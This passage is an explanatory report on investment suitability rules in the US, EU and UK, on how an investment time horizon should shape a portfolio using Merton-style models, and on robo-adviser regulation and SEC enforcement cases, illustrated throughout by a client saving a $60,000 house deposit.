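Neither rule ranks the nine profile facts. Neither makes a short horizon override a high risk tolerance, or sets a maximum share of stocks for money that a client needs within five years. The SEC and FINRA leave both questions to professional judgment. This is sensible in one respect, since a rigid limit would also bind a client who could easily postpone her purchase. But without a limit, a customer who complains about her advice cannot point to a number that the broker exceeded.

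The SEC's interpretation for advisers is a little more definite. An adviser should consider whether they are recommending the investment only to clients who "can and are willing to tolerate the risks", and for whom the possible benefits may justify those risks. The woman's rating of 8 shows only that she is willing to tolerate the risks, and without other savings she probably can't.

A fiduciary has to adopt the client's goals, and this client might prefer a chance at a larger house to the near-certainty of a small one. If she does, and she understands that she could lose a third of the money and have to rent for several more years, an adviser could reasonably recommend more risk. But that would be a different objective from buying a house in three years. An adviser cannot infer it from a general question about willingness to take risk and would have to ask her about it directly.

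The rest of her wealth matters too. The SEC judges advice in the context of the client's objectives and the portfolio the adviser manages for her. In its example, a derivative could suit a conservative client as a hedge against a risk she already has, but she should perhaps avoid a purely speculative one. Similarly, $42,000 in stocks would be much less of a problem for someone with another $600,000 in the bank.

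European law separates the conditions more clearly. Under Article 54, the recommendation must meet the client's objectives, including her risk tolerance. She must be able to bear the related risks financially, in a way consistent with those objectives, and she must have the knowledge and experience to understand them. ESMA's 2018 *Guidelines on suitability* lists among MiFID II's changes a stronger requirement to consider risk tolerance and the ability to bear losses.

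All of these conditions have to hold, so a high score on one cannot make up for failure on another. Suppose a firm gives the woman 8 out of 10 for risk tolerance and 2 out of 10 for horizon, averages them to 5, and recommends a portfolio with half its money in stocks. If stocks then fall by a third, she loses $10,000 of her $60,000. Under the European test, the firm must still ask whether she could bear that loss and buy the house. The test does not specify how large a loss is bearable, but the firm cannot use her risk tolerance to answer that question.

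When the firm advises a retail client, it must also give her a suitability report explaining how the recommendation meets her objectives and circumstances, with reference to the investment term she requires, her attitude to risk and her capacity for loss. The US rules have no equivalent requirement that names all three.

American brokers must also avoid recommending an excessive series of trades, a duty that FINRA calls quantitative suitability. It originally applied only to brokers who controlled the account. The SEC left that condition out of Regulation Best Interest, and FINRA dropped it from Rule 2111 in 2020.

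A short horizon makes repeated trading costs harder to recover. If the woman moved the whole deposit five times at a cost of 1 percent each time, she would pay about $3,000. At 3 percent annual interest, the deposit would earn only about $5,600 over the three years.

### Comparing the alternatives

A recommendation may fit the client and still be worse than something else the firm could have offered. The text of the care obligation does not mention alternatives, but in its bulletin the SEC staff takes the view that a broker or adviser should consider "reasonably available alternatives" before concluding that advice is in the client's best interest. In the EU, binding rules require firms to assess whether equivalent products could meet the client's profile, taking cost and complexity into account, and to weigh the costs and benefits when they recommend switching from one investment to another.

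The client's horizon should determine which products the professional compares. Someone could compare five stock index funds, choose the one with the lowest fee and produce a file that looks thorough, without considering a savings account or short-dated government bonds. The SEC makes a related point that an adviser need not recommend the cheapest option, and that doing so does not by itself fulfil the duty.

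The SEC uses a private equity fund, which invests in companies that don't trade on a stock exchange, as its example of an expensive product that can be justified. Such a fund might be in the best interest of an experienced client with high risk tolerance if it suits the client's overall portfolio, despite higher fees and much less liquidity. The woman with the deposit also has a high risk tolerance, but she could not use the fund because it might not return her money in time.

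A firm with a limited product menu must still make suitable recommendations. Under Regulation Best Interest, a broker must disclose material limits on what it can recommend, and must have policies to stop those limits from leading it to put its own interests first. A firm that sells only stock funds, for example, needs a reasonable basis for recommending one to a particular customer. If none fits, it should recommend none; this is explicit in the European rules.

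### Keeping the match current

Regulation Best Interest applies only "at the time the recommendation is made", so a broker who never hears from a client again generally does not have to notice that the client's time horizon has fallen from three years to one.

A new recommendation starts the process again, and FINRA explicitly includes recommendations to "hold" securities. If the woman calls after two years to ask whether to keep her investments and the broker says yes, the broker has to consider a horizon of one year. If the broker has agreed to monitor her account, the SEC treats silence after an agreed review as an implicit recommendation to hold.

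When FINRA introduced the new profile facts, it did not require firms to update the paperwork for every existing account, so old records can remain in use for a long time. A separate SEC rule generally requires brokers to send customers their recorded details to check at least every 36 months, which for this client would be about when she was due to buy the house.

An investment adviser with an ongoing relationship has to do more. The SEC says the adviser will generally need to update a retail client's profile and adjust the advice if her circumstances change. The SEC wrote in its 2018 proposal that an adviser "must" do this, but softened the wording after comments. It lists a change in tax law, the client's retirement and a change in her marital status as examples of events that might prompt a new inquiry.

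Those examples do not include the approach of a known date, but the duty to monitor should cover it even if the adviser has nothing new to ask the client. How often the adviser must review the portfolio depends on the relationship. A client who pays a yearly percentage of her portfolio can expect fairly extensive monitoring, though the two can agree on, for example, quarterly reviews if the adviser discloses this fully and the client gives informed consent. A client who pays once for a single financial plan usually cannot expect monitoring or updates.

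A paid chat assistant doesn't fit either description neatly. The user pays every month, and the assistant may remember her plans, but she may ask about investments only once. If the provider is an investment adviser, it could argue that each answer is one-time advice, but it could not remove the duty with a notice. Under the SEC's interpretation, a statement that an adviser will not act as a fiduciary is inconsistent with the Investment Advisers Act, although the adviser and client may agree on a narrower service.

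European and UK firms that have an ongoing relationship with a client must have procedures to keep the client's information adequate and up to date. If a firm provides periodic suitability assessments, it must carry them out at least once a year. A yearly review can still come too late for a client with a short deadline, such as a house purchase, so a sensible firm would schedule one well before that date.

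### Judging advice without hindsight

Under Regulation Best Interest, American regulators judge a recommendation by whether the broker had a reasonable basis when making it, not by the loss that usually prompts a client's complaint. The SEC confirmed in the adopting release that it would not assess compliance in hindsight.

Whether a recommendation complies depends on the broker's basis for making it, not on how the investment later performs. Suppose a broker puts a woman's whole house deposit into a stock fund without asking what the money is for, and the fund rises 40 percent. She buys a bigger house and never complains, but the broker still had no reasonable basis for the advice. Another broker learns when she needs the money and recommends short-dated government bonds. Stocks then double, and she feels that she missed out. That broker has complied, because the recommendation was sound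 on the facts available at the time.

An adviser can also violate the rules without intending harm. The SEC cites court decisions holding that simple negligence is enough to violate one of the two main antifraud provisions that enforce the fiduciary duty. The other requires intent or something close to it. An adviser who carelessly fails to ask when a client needs her money can therefore violate the first provision, even if the adviser believed that stocks would do well.

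Evidence of what the professional knew, asked and considered matters most in such a case. Regulation Best Interest requires brokers to maintain and enforce written policies designed to achieve compliance, and the SEC amended its record-keeping rules at the same time to cover information that brokers collect from retail customers. An examiner would learn far more about the quality of the advice from a note reading "house purchase, spring 2029, no other savings" than from three years of returns.

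### What Europe and the UK changed in 2026

The EU came close to changing its suitability test in 2026. The Retail Investment Strategy, a package meant to encourage households to invest, included a directive amending MiFID II. Negotiators for the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, reached a provisional deal in December 2025. Matheson's *The Retail Investment Strategy* (2026) reports that the Council endorsed the final technical text in June 2026.

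The Parliament rejected the directive on November 12. The margin was 15 votes, according to *Making investors out of Europeans* (2026), a statement from Renew Europe, the political group of the Parliament's lead negotiator. *Plenary round-up* (2026), from the Parliament's research service (EPRS), reports that the file is now with the Council. The existing suitability test therefore remains in force.

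Under the deal, advisers recommending diversified, non-complex and cost-efficient products would no longer have had to assess a client's knowledge and experience as part of that test, according to A&O Shearman's *Council of EU and EP reach provisional agreement*. The law firm's summary still lists financial situation, risk tolerance and objectives among the things advisers must assess, so the questions most relevant to the woman's deposit would have remained. In *EU Retail Investment Strategy*, Linklaters expected most of the changes to take effect around the second quarter of 2029.

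The Parliament approved a companion regulation on key information documents at the same session. It adds a "Product at a glance" section to these documents and makes risks, costs and expected returns more visible. This may help a client or adviser understand a product, but the documents cannot show when the client needs the money.

The UK has gone further by creating targeted support, an alternative to individual advice. Firms with the necessary permission can use it to recommend investments or pension choices designed for groups of consumers with similar characteristics. The Financial Conduct Authority confirmed the rules on February 26, 2026, according to its page *Supporting consumers' pensions and investment decisions* (2025), and the regime began on April 6. Firms do not have to assess each person's suitability, but A&O Shearman's *UK FCA near-final rules on new targeted support for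 pensions* (2025) notes that they must still follow product governance rules and the Consumer Duty, the UK's general standard for how firms treat retail customers.

A firm needs reasonable grounds to believe that its support "would achieve a better position for the client" than no support, according to the regulator, quoted in Investment International's *FCA confirms introduction of targeted support from spring 2026* (2025). Whether it has those grounds depends heavily on how it defines the group. Suppose it suggests a stock fund to everyone under 40 with a large cash balance and no investments. The woman would belong to that group, and she could lose the house if she followed the suggestion. If the firm limits the group to people who don't expect to need the money for at least five years, she falls outside it. The firm has to include the time horizon in the group's definition because it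 won't fully assess each member later.

Targeted support does not replace the suitability rules for firms that give individual advice. The table sets the main regimes side by side.

| Regime | Time horizon | Ability to bear loss | Missing facts | Updating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation Best Interest | Named in the profile | No separate test; part of finances, liquidity needs and risk tolerance | No recommendation without enough facts for a reasonable basis | At each new recommendation, or as agreed |
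| FINRA Rule 2111 | Named in the profile | As above | Seek the fact, or document why it is irrelevant | At each new recommendation, including "hold" |
| US adviser's fiduciary duty | Implied by the client's goals; named as a factor in choosing investments | Client must be able and willing to bear the risk | Reasonable inquiry before advising | Generally needed in ongoing relationships, not for one-time advice |
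| EU and UK suitability rules | Intended holding period, where relevant | Separate condition | No recommendation without the necessary information | Up-to-date information in ongoing relationships; any periodic assessment at least yearly |
| UK targeted support | Depends on how the firm defines the group | No individual assessment | Reasonable grounds to expect a better position | No individual suitability review |

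## How a time horizon should change a portfolio

The suitability rules require an adviser to consider when the client needs her money, but they don't specify how much less she should hold in stocks if she needs it in three years rather than thirty. Economists have worked on that question since the 1960s, and their best-known result is that, under certain assumptions, the horizon should make no difference. Those assumptions fail for most clients, and how a client's horizon should change her portfolio depends on which ones fail for her.

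### The Merton share

The economist Robert Merton (1969), in *Lifetime Portfolio Selection under Uncertainty*, asked how an investor should divide her wealth between a risky asset and a safe one if she can change the division at any moment. For the case that matters here, the answer is a short formula:

w = (m - r) / (g s^2)

Here w is the share of wealth in the risky asset, which we can take to be the stock market. The expected yearly return on stocks is m and the safe interest rate is r, so m - r is the reward for taking risk. Volatility, s, is the standard deviation of the yearly stock return. Relative risk aversion, g, measures how much the investor dislikes proportional swings in her wealth. An investor with a g of 4 would give up about 2 percent of her wealth to avoid a coin toss that would raise or lower it by 10 percent.

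Suppose stocks return 7 percent a year on average with volatility of 16 percent, the safe rate is 2 percent, and g is 4. Then w = 0.05 / (4 × 0.0256) = 0.488, or about 49 percent in stocks.

The formula balances expected return against risk. Putting a share w in stocks adds w(m - r) to the expected yearly return, but for this kind of investor the added risk is as bad as losing g w^2 s^2 / 2 a year for certain. The added return grows in proportion to w and the risk penalty grows with its square, so the first few thousand dollars in stocks are worth more to her than the last few. The added return exceeds the penalty by the most at the Merton share. At 49 percent, stocks add 2.4 percentage points of expected return, with a risk penalty of 1.2 points. At 100 percent, they add 5 points with a penalty of 5.1, which leaves this investor slightly worse off than if she owned no stocks.

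The answer is only as accurate as its inputs. If stocks return 6 percent instead of 7, the share in stocks drops to 39 percent. The lecture notes *Portfolio Choice with CRRA Utility (Merton-Samuelson)* use an 8-point reward for risk, 20 percent volatility and a risk aversion g of 2, which puts everything in stocks. Nobody can observe the future average return on stocks, and converting a client's 8 out of 10 for willingness to take risk into a value of g takes judgment.

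### Why the horizon drops out

Merton described the share given by the formula as "a constant independent of W or t", where W is wealth and t is time. This confirmed a theorem that Paul Samuelson had proved in a companion paper. According to The Economist's *Robert Merton and the effect of time on portfolio choice* (2019), the folk wisdom of the day held that young people should take more risk because stocks become safer over time.

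The trade-off above explains why Samuelson and Merton disagreed. An investor with twenty years collects the yearly reward and bears the yearly cost twenty times. Multiplying both by twenty doesn't change which share makes the reward exceed the cost by the most, so the best share is the same as for an investor with one year.

Merton named two assumptions behind this. Relative risk aversion must be constant, meaning that the investor minds a 10 percent loss equally whether she is rich or poor. Returns must also be independent, so that a bad year doesn't change the odds for the next. The set-up also assumes that all of the investor's income comes from her investments and none from a job, which matters at least as much for ordinary savers. She has no large bill to pay on a particular day, and can respond to a loss by spending a little less every year from then on.

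Household behavior gives some reason to doubt constant risk aversion. *Horizon Length and Portfolio Risk* cites data in which the poorest fifth of households kept over 80 percent of their portfolios in liquid assets, against less than 15 percent for the richest fifth. The difference may reflect attitudes to risk, or only that poorer households need their money sooner.

### The chance of a loss after three years and after twenty

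Merton's model of stock prices also lets an adviser estimate how likely a client is to lose money by a given date. The model assumes that the logarithm of growth follows a bell curve, so the final value is "lognormal". Over T years, the curve has a mean of (m - s^2/2)T and a standard deviation of s√T. The s^2/2 term is subtracted because volatility lowers compound growth. For example, a 10 percent loss followed by a 10 percent gain leaves an investor down 1 percent.

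With the same figures as before, the mean is 0.07 - 0.0128 = 0.0572 a year. For an all-stock portfolio held for three years:

- The mean log growth is 3 × 0.0572 = 0.172, and the standard deviation is 0.16 × √3 = 0.277.
- A loss means log growth below zero, which is 0.172 / 0.277 = 0.62 standard deviations below the mean. The normal distribution puts 27 percent of outcomes below that point.
- A loss of more than 20 percent means log growth below ln(0.8) = -0.223. That is (0.223 + 0.172) / 0.277 = 1.42 standard deviations below the mean, with a probability of about 8 percent.

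After twenty years the mean is 1.144 and the standard deviation is 0.716. Zero is 1.60 standard deviations below the mean, so the chance of a loss is about 5.5 percent.

The next table shows the three-year calculation for the woman with the $60,000 house deposit, assuming she adds nothing to her savings and restores the split between stocks and the safe asset as prices move.

| Share in stocks | Chance of ending below $60,000 | Chance of ending below $48,000 | Amount she would exceed 19 times in 20 |
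|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | None | $63,700 (certain) |
| 20% | 6% | Negligible | $59,800 |
| 49% | 18% | 0.5% | $54,400 |
| 70% | 23% | 3% | $50,500 |
| 100% | 27% | 8% | $45,200 |

Real markets have extreme years more often than a bell curve implies, so the chances of a large loss are probably somewhat higher than these figures. Holding 70 percent in stocks would leave her about $7,000 better off on average than holding the safe asset, but with nearly a one-in-four chance of ending up with less than she started with.

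### Whether time removes the risk

The fall from 27 percent to 5.5 percent measures only how often an investor loses, not how much, but it is the usual evidence that stocks become safe if she holds them long enough.

If the whole $60,000 stays in stocks, the middle 90 percent of outcomes run from about $45,000 to $112,000 after three years, and from about $58,000 to $611,000 after twenty. The safe asset would have grown to about $89,500 by then, and stocks have a 15 percent chance of finishing below that. The chance of losing more than half the money rises with time, from about 0.1 percent after three years to 0.5 percent after twenty.

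A longer horizon makes an investor's average yearly return more predictable, but not the final sum she will spend. The standard deviation of the average falls from 16 percentage points over one year to 3.6 over twenty, but even a small difference in the average compounds over twenty years into a large difference in the final sum.

Jagannathan, in *Why Should Older People Invest Less in Stocks Than Younger People?*, examines three common reasons for advising the young to hold more stocks. The paper rejects the arguments that a long horizon makes stocks less risky and that young people need stocks to meet large obligations such as college fees. A house deposit is the same kind of obligation, and needing a large sum does not make a loss easier to bear.

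### Returns that partly reverse

A longer horizon would reduce risk per year if good years tended to follow bad ones. Economists call this pattern mean reversion, and it means that one year's return is not independent of the last. Some historical evidence supports it. Jeremy Siegel, using more than two centuries of American data, found that the variance of stock returns per year was much lower over several decades than over short periods.

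Pastor and Stambaugh (2009), in *Are Stocks Really Less Volatile in the Long Run?*, accept that mean reversion exists but argue that other kinds of uncertainty outweigh it. Even with 206 years of returns, an investor does not know the true average. If she overestimates it by one percentage point, her forecast is off by about three points after three years and thirty after thirty, because the same error enters every year. She also can't tell how attractive the market is today or will become. Allowing for all this, they estimate that the variance per year over a thirty-year horizon is nearly 1.5 times the variance over one year.

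Earlier studies that allowed for unknown average returns still found that stocks have less risk per year over long horizons. They assumed that investors could determine the market's current expected return from indicators such as the dividend yield, whereas Pastor and Stambaugh treat those indicators as imperfect. Pastor and Stambaugh's assumption seems more realistic, but an adviser could reasonably accept either.

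The dispute matters much less for the house deposit. In the simplest version of Pastor and Stambaugh's calculation, not knowing the average return adds about a seventh to the variance per year over thirty years, but only 1.5 percent over three years. Mean reversion would help the woman only if the recovery came before she had to sell.

### Future wages

A stronger reason for the young to hold more stocks is that most of their wealth is in earnings they haven't received yet. A steady salary resembles a bond, since it pays a fairly predictable amount each year whatever the stock market does. Someone with many years of salary ahead already owns a large safe asset, so she can put more of her savings in stocks without taking too much risk overall.

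Choi, Liu and Liu (2025), in *Practical Finance*, turn this into a rule that a spreadsheet can calculate. They multiply the Merton share by 1 + H/W, where H is the present value of future wages and retirement benefits and W is financial wealth. Their example is a 55-year-old with a $1 million portfolio who expects $100,000 a year through age 66 and $40,000 a year afterwards. They assume fairly high risk aversion (g = 7) and a modest reward for holding stocks, so her Merton share is only 15.5 percent. Because her future income is uncertain, they discount her wages at almost 10 percent a year and value the whole stream at $924,805. The rule gives 15.5 × 1.92, or about 30 percent in stocks. A full numerical solution gives 33 percent.

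As she ages, H shrinks and W usually grows, so the recommended share falls. This gives the familiar advice a sounder basis than the supposed safety of long horizons. (Language models repeat the pattern: Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, found that the stock shares GPT-5.2 recommended declined after age 45.)

The argument holds only if wages don't move with the stock market. When they do, Choi and colleagues subtract a correction from the share held in stocks. If a 10 percent fall in stocks lowered the 55-year-old's lasting income by 2 percent, her stock share would drop from 30 percent to about 11. The link between wages and stocks is close to zero for the average household, but it may be much stronger for a stockbroker or an employee paid in company shares. Jagannathan's article makes the same exception and concludes that people whose pay closely follows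 the market should move *toward* stocks as they age.

Applying the wage argument without care would ruin the house purchase. In one case that Choi and colleagues solve, a 45-year-old with a g of 7 should hold only stocks until her savings exceed 1.6 times her yearly income. A 35-year-old with $60,000 and an ordinary salary would probably get the same advice. But the investor in that model never buys a house, so she can absorb a loss by spending slightly less in each of the next fifty years. The woman with the deposit has to absorb the whole loss when she buys in 2029, because her salary from 2035 onward, though part of her wealth, can't be used to pay the seller.

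### Saving more, or waiting

Future wages help her to the extent that she can save more of them before the deadline. If her investments did badly and she could save another $300 a month, she would have $10,800 more after three years, enough to cover the $9,500 shortfall in the 70 percent row of the table. This money counts only if she isn't already planning to save it.

*Labor Supply Flexibility and Portfolio Choice in a Life-Cycle Model* (Bodie, Merton and Samuelson, 1992) shows that people who can later change how much they work, or when they retire, can take more investment risk now. The young usually have more of this freedom than the old. A nurse who can pick up extra shifts also has it, but a salaried employee with two small children may have very little at any age.

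The other way to absorb a loss is to wait. With everything in stocks, the woman has a 27 percent chance of being below $60,000 after three years. If she is willing to wait another three years, the chance of being below $60,000 on both dates is about 13 percent. A movable deadline therefore roughly halves her risk, which is a large benefit but smaller than people tend to expect. If stocks are down after three years, and returns don't tend to reverse, there is about an even chance that they will still be down three years later.

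### A fixed sum due on a fixed date

The Merton share assumes that a given percentage loss hurts about equally at any level of wealth. This assumption fails for someone who needs a particular sum for a house, because a loss that takes her below that sum means she loses the house. Merton himself noted that if an investor values final wealth in a way that doesn't fit his formula, "systematic effects of age will appear" in her best choices.

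In a standard extension of the model, the investor first sets aside enough of the safe asset to guarantee the sum she needs, then applies the Merton share only to what is left. If the woman needs $60,000 in three years and the safe rate is 2 percent, she must set aside $56,500 today. She then puts 49 percent of the remaining $3,500 into stocks, which is $1,700, or less than 3 percent of her savings.

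The horizon now matters a great deal. If she needed the same $60,000 in twenty years, setting aside $40,200 would guarantee it, and the share in stocks would rise to 16 percent. The share rises because the safe asset has more time to grow, so guaranteeing the goal takes less of her money. Stocks are no safer in this version of the model than in the original.

This model is harsh for a house purchase because it treats finishing one dollar short as intolerable. In practice, she might negotiate, borrow a little more or choose a smaller place. The safe asset also doesn't fully protect her, since house prices may rise faster than her savings. Still, a client with no other savings is more like the investor in this model than Merton's original investor.

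### A range of defensible portfolios

None of these models gives an adviser one correct number, and an adviser doesn't need one, because moderate errors around the best share do little harm. For the investor with a g of 4 and no fixed sum to protect, holding 30 or 70 percent in stocks instead of 49 is about as bad as losing a quarter of a percentage point of return a year, or less. Doubt about the inputs widens the range of reasonable shares further. Two competent advisers could recommend 35 and 65 percent to the same person and both be able to defend their advice.

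Holding no stocks or only stocks is harder to defend for long-term savings. Across 5,103 combinations of assumptions, Choi and colleagues compared simple rules with the best possible lifetime strategy. Holding a percentage of savings in stocks equal to 100 minus one's age cost an average of 2 percent of lifetime consumption, and holding a constant 60 percent cost 3.75 percent. Never owning stocks cost 7.86 percent, and owning only stocks cost 11.85 percent. An adviser can therefore fail a client saving for a distant retirement by recommending too little risk as well as too much.

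The width of the range depends on the client. The table below shows the set-aside calculation for $60,000 over three years, for the investor with a g of 4 and for one with a g of 2, who is much more willing to take risk.

| Sum the client must have in three years | Share in stocks, g = 4 | Share in stocks, g = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 98% |
| $50,000 | 11% | 21% |
| $60,000 | 3% | 6% |

A change in the client's attitude to risk moves the recommended share in stocks by 49 percentage points when nothing is due, but by only three when she needs the full $60,000. An adviser is therefore right to give her attitude a lot of weight in the first case. The exact percentages depend on the rigid assumption about falling short, and a fair reviewer would allow some room above them. Recommending 15 or 20 percent in stocks might be defensible if the client understood that she could end up slightly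 short. Holding no stocks at all is also easy to justify over three years.

For money the client will need soon, the upper limit on risk is fairly firm, and a high risk tolerance score does little to raise it. A reviewer can reject 70 percent in stocks for the house deposit without knowing whether the best figure is 3 percent or 15. Other savings, spare income or a flexible purchase date could change that verdict. An adviser who recommends 70 percent should be able to point to at least one of these in the client's file.

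## What regulators have done about robo-advisers

Robo-advisers automated suitability decisions years before people began asking chat assistants about their savings, so American regulators had to work out early how the rules apply when no human reads the client's answers. In guidance and examinations, they have criticized short questionnaires and untested software. But the SEC's best-known penalties have been for what firms told clients or failed to tell them, not for putting a client in the wrong portfolio.

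### From a questionnaire to a portfolio

A client fills in an online questionnaire. Software scores her answers and assigns her to an investor profile, such as "conservative" or "aggressive". Each profile has a ready-made portfolio, often of exchange-traded funds. The firm typically has authority to trade in her account, so the software buys the funds and later rebalances them, selling some of those that have grown beyond their intended share and buying more of those that have fallen below it.

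FINRA's March 2016 *Report on Digital Investment Advice* draws on a review of digital advice tools. The tools that clients used directly had between four and twelve questions, and most firms had five to eight investor profiles. One firm checked portfolios daily and rebalanced any that had drifted 3 percent from their target.

Morgan Lewis' *Investment Adviser Perspectives* (2017), a law firm's collection of official documents on robo-advisers, includes the questions that FINRA recorded from three services. The woman with the $60,000 house deposit would have had a different experience with each service.

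The first service had twelve questions. One was about the purpose of the account and included "major upcoming expenses" among the choices. Another was about how many years remained before she needed the money, and she could have reported her three-year deadline there.

The second service had seven questions, which covered her age, income, household and savings, what she wanted from an adviser, whether she cared more about gains or losses, and what she would do if her portfolio fell 10 percent in a month. She could have answered all seven truthfully without the firm learning about the house. A 35-year-old who would buy more stocks after a fall looks like someone saving for retirement.

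The third service let her choose a safety net, retirement or general investing as her first goal. A house deposit doesn't quite fit any of them. "General investing" is probably the closest, but if she had chosen it, the firm still would not have known when she needed the money. It could not have taken that date into account when choosing her portfolio, however good its table of portfolios was.

In a joint alert in May 2015, the SEC and FINRA warned investors that an automated tool might estimate a client's time horizon from her age alone, even if she needs some of the money in a few years to buy a home.

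### What FINRA and SEC staff advised

Firms can also turn the same facts into very different portfolios. FINRA cited a September 2015 comparison by the research firm Cerulli Associates, in which seven services recommended putting between 51 and 90 percent in stocks for a hypothetical 27-year-old saving for retirement. With such a long horizon, that spread does not show that any of the seven recommendations was unsuitable. FINRA concluded that a firm should understand the assumptions in its software and check that it agrees with them.

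In an example similar to the house deposit, FINRA compared two 25-year-olds. The one saving for retirement probably has more capacity for loss than the one who will spend the money on graduate school in three years. FINRA wanted firms to assess both a client's capacity for risk and her willingness to take it, and warned that problems can arise when her willingness exceeds her capacity.

Some firms averaged a client's contradictory answers. FINRA called this a poor practice because it can leave her with more risk than she can tolerate. Using the more cautious answer is safer, although she may end up with less risk than she wants. FINRA preferred that firms point out the contradiction and ask further questions. It also advised them to contact a client who frequently changes her profile and find out why.

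A coding error in a robo-adviser can affect every client whose answers lead to the faulty step, whereas a human adviser who misunderstands a product may give bad advice to a few dozen people. FINRA therefore advised firms to test a tool's output before they use it and regularly afterwards, and to name the people responsible for supervising it. It also suggested that a firm should be able to explain to regulators how the tool works.

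FINRA's report had limited force because it created no new legal requirements and FINRA's rules apply to brokers, while robo-advisers are typically investment advisers. SEC staff (2017) followed with guidance for those advisers in February.

The SEC staff observed that some robo-advisers built a portfolio from only a client's age, income and financial goals. Others also asked about investment horizon, risk tolerance or living expenses. Some questionnaires gave clients no room to explain their answers, and some firms gave employees no way to ask follow-up questions. The staff suggested that firms consider whether their questions were clear and produced enough information for suitable advice. They also suggested an on-screen warning when a client's answers seem inconsistent, or a system that flags the conflict for someone at the firm to review.

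The staff were also concerned that many robo-advisers let a client reject the recommended portfolio and choose another, which better questions would not prevent. The woman might report her three-year deadline, receive a cautious recommendation, and then choose the aggressive portfolio because she likes risk. The staff thought a firm should consider telling her why the cautious one may be more appropriate.

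They also advised firms to test their code, tell clients about changes that could materially affect their portfolios, and avoid implying that advice about a single goal, such as a large purchase, was a comprehensive financial plan.

Most of this guidance listed things a firm "may wish to consider", so a firm with a three-question form had not automatically broken a rule. But the duty to give suitable advice was binding, and a firm that ignored the staff's suggestions would need another way to show that it knew enough about its clients.

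In a September 2017 information request, which Morgan Lewis reprinted, SEC examiners asked a firm for the formula behind each client's risk rating and a list of the questions it used to judge suitability. They also asked for any reports of mismatches, such as a client with low risk tolerance in an aggressive strategy, and the firm's procedures for handling outdated client information. With the formula and a client's answers, an examiner could work out why the client had received her portfolio.

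That same month, the New York attorney general's office asked a firm what controls, if any, it had to identify people for whom its robo-adviser might not be appropriate, such as those with little or no savings.

### What examiners found in 2021

The SEC's examiners published their findings on November 9, 2021, in a risk alert, a notice to the industry about common problems that doesn't name firms. Dechert's *SEC Division of Examinations Issues Risk Alert Regarding Electronic Investment Advice* (2021) reports that the examiners sent deficiency letters to nearly all of the advisers they examined. These letters list problems for the firm to correct and carry no fine.

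Some questionnaires were still very short. According to ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Finds Widespread Deficiencies Among Robo-Advisors* (2021), SEC examiners observed that some firms "relied on just a few data points to formulate investment advice", and doubted that these firms could form a reasonable belief that the advice was in each client's best interest. They also criticized firms whose policies did not provide for periodically asking clients whether their circumstances had changed.

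According to Dechert, many advisers did not test whether their advice matched clients' objectives or otherwise met the duty of care. Weak supervision increased the risk of coding, rebalancing and trading errors, and of software that could not handle unusual markets. Firms that used another company's platform under their own brand often had no procedures for assessing that company's practices. More than half of the advisers used contracts or other documents that limited their liability in ways that might be inconsistent with their fiduciary duty.

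The examiners also described better practices. Some advisers tested their algorithms at least quarterly and involved compliance staff or portfolio managers as well as the developers. Most restricted who could change the code. The examiners did not criticize the portfolio management of advisers that had adequate compliance programs and followed them.

The examiners described how firms worked, but did not report how many clients ended up in unsuitable portfolios or whether any with a short horizon lost money they needed. A firm that asked only three questions could still recommend a reasonable portfolio by luck, especially to a typical client saving for retirement.

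The law firm Dechert argued that the rules suit human advisers better than software. In its view, regulators have tended to treat the consistency of automated advice, one of its greatest strengths, as a failure to individualize it. The objection has some merit where examiners criticized firms for not giving clients access to an adviser who knew their account. It is less persuasive about questionnaires, because a firm can apply one rule to everyone and still give individual advice if the rule uses the facts that matter. If the rule ignores the woman's deadline, the firm will wrongly treat her like a retirement saver.

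### Enforcement cases from 2018 to 2024

The SEC brought its first two cases against robo-advisers in December 2018. The table lists those cases and the main ones that followed, all of which ended in settlements.

| Firm and year | Legal basis | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Wealthfront, 2018 | Antifraud, advertising, referral payments, compliance, records and filings | $250,000 |
| Hedgeable, 2018 | Antifraud, advertising, compliance and records | $80,000 |
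| Wahed Invest, 2022 | Misleading statements, fiduciary duty and compliance | $300,000 |
| Schwab, 2022 | Antifraud and advertising | $187 million |
| Betterment, 2023 | Antifraud, compliance and records | $9 million |
| Delphia, 2024 | Misleading statements about AI | $225,000 |
| Global Predictions, 2024 | Misleading statements about AI | $175,000 |
| Ally Invest, 2026 | Antifraud | $500,000 |

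**Wealthfront** managed more than $11 billion and offered tax-loss harvesting, which means selling an investment that has fallen in value so that the client can deduct the loss from other gains or income and pay less tax. If the client buys the same or a substantially identical investment within 30 days (a wash sale), that benefit is postponed.

The SEC found in *In the Matter of Wealthfront Advisers, LLC* (2018) that from October 2012 to May 2016, Wealthfront told clients in a document on its website that it monitored all their accounts to avoid wash sales, but had not programmed its software to do so. Wash sales occurred in at least 31 percent of the accounts enrolled in its tax-loss harvesting service. They made up about 2.3 percent of the tax losses harvested from 2014 to 2016, so the average client probably lost little. Wealthfront also republished favorable tweets by its own employees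 and investors without disclosing their interest, and paid bloggers about $97,000 for referrals without the required disclosures.

**Hedgeable**, a much smaller firm with $81 million under management, published a "Robo-Index" comparing its clients' returns with those of two competitors. According to the SEC's order, *In the Matter of Hedgeable, Inc* (2018), the comparison included 22 client accounts for 2014 and 38 for 2015 and left out 1,104 others. The firm counted only accounts that had stayed open and invested for a full calendar year, and clients who stay tend to be those who have done well. It estimated its competitors' returns from information on their websites, and it presented its own two-year return of 4.2 percent as a yearly figure.

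The SEC (2018) announced the two settlements as cases about false disclosures. The violations would have been the same even if a Wealthfront or Hedgeable client had held an excellent portfolio for her circumstances.

**Wahed Invest**, which offers portfolios that comply with Islamic law, advertised its own investment funds before any existed. The SEC (2022) found that it had also promised to rebalance clients' accounts periodically and had not done so. When Wahed launched an exchange-traded fund in July 2019, it used clients' assets to seed the fund. The Investment Adviser Association's *SEC Fines Adviser for Misleading Clients on Faith-Based Investment Strategy* adds that Wahed did not disclose the resulting conflict of interest. Besides paying a penalty, Wahed had to hire an independent compliance consultant, according to MFDF's *Robo-Adviser Sanctioned for Compliance Failures, Non-Adherence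 to Investment Process* (2022).

Wahed's lack of rebalancing comes close to a suitability failure. A portfolio that starts with 60 percent in stocks will have 69 percent in stocks if they rise by half and everything else stays level. A client near her deadline would then be taking more risk just when she should be taking less. But the SEC objected that Wahed had promised to rebalance and had not done so. It did not find that any client's portfolio had drifted too far.

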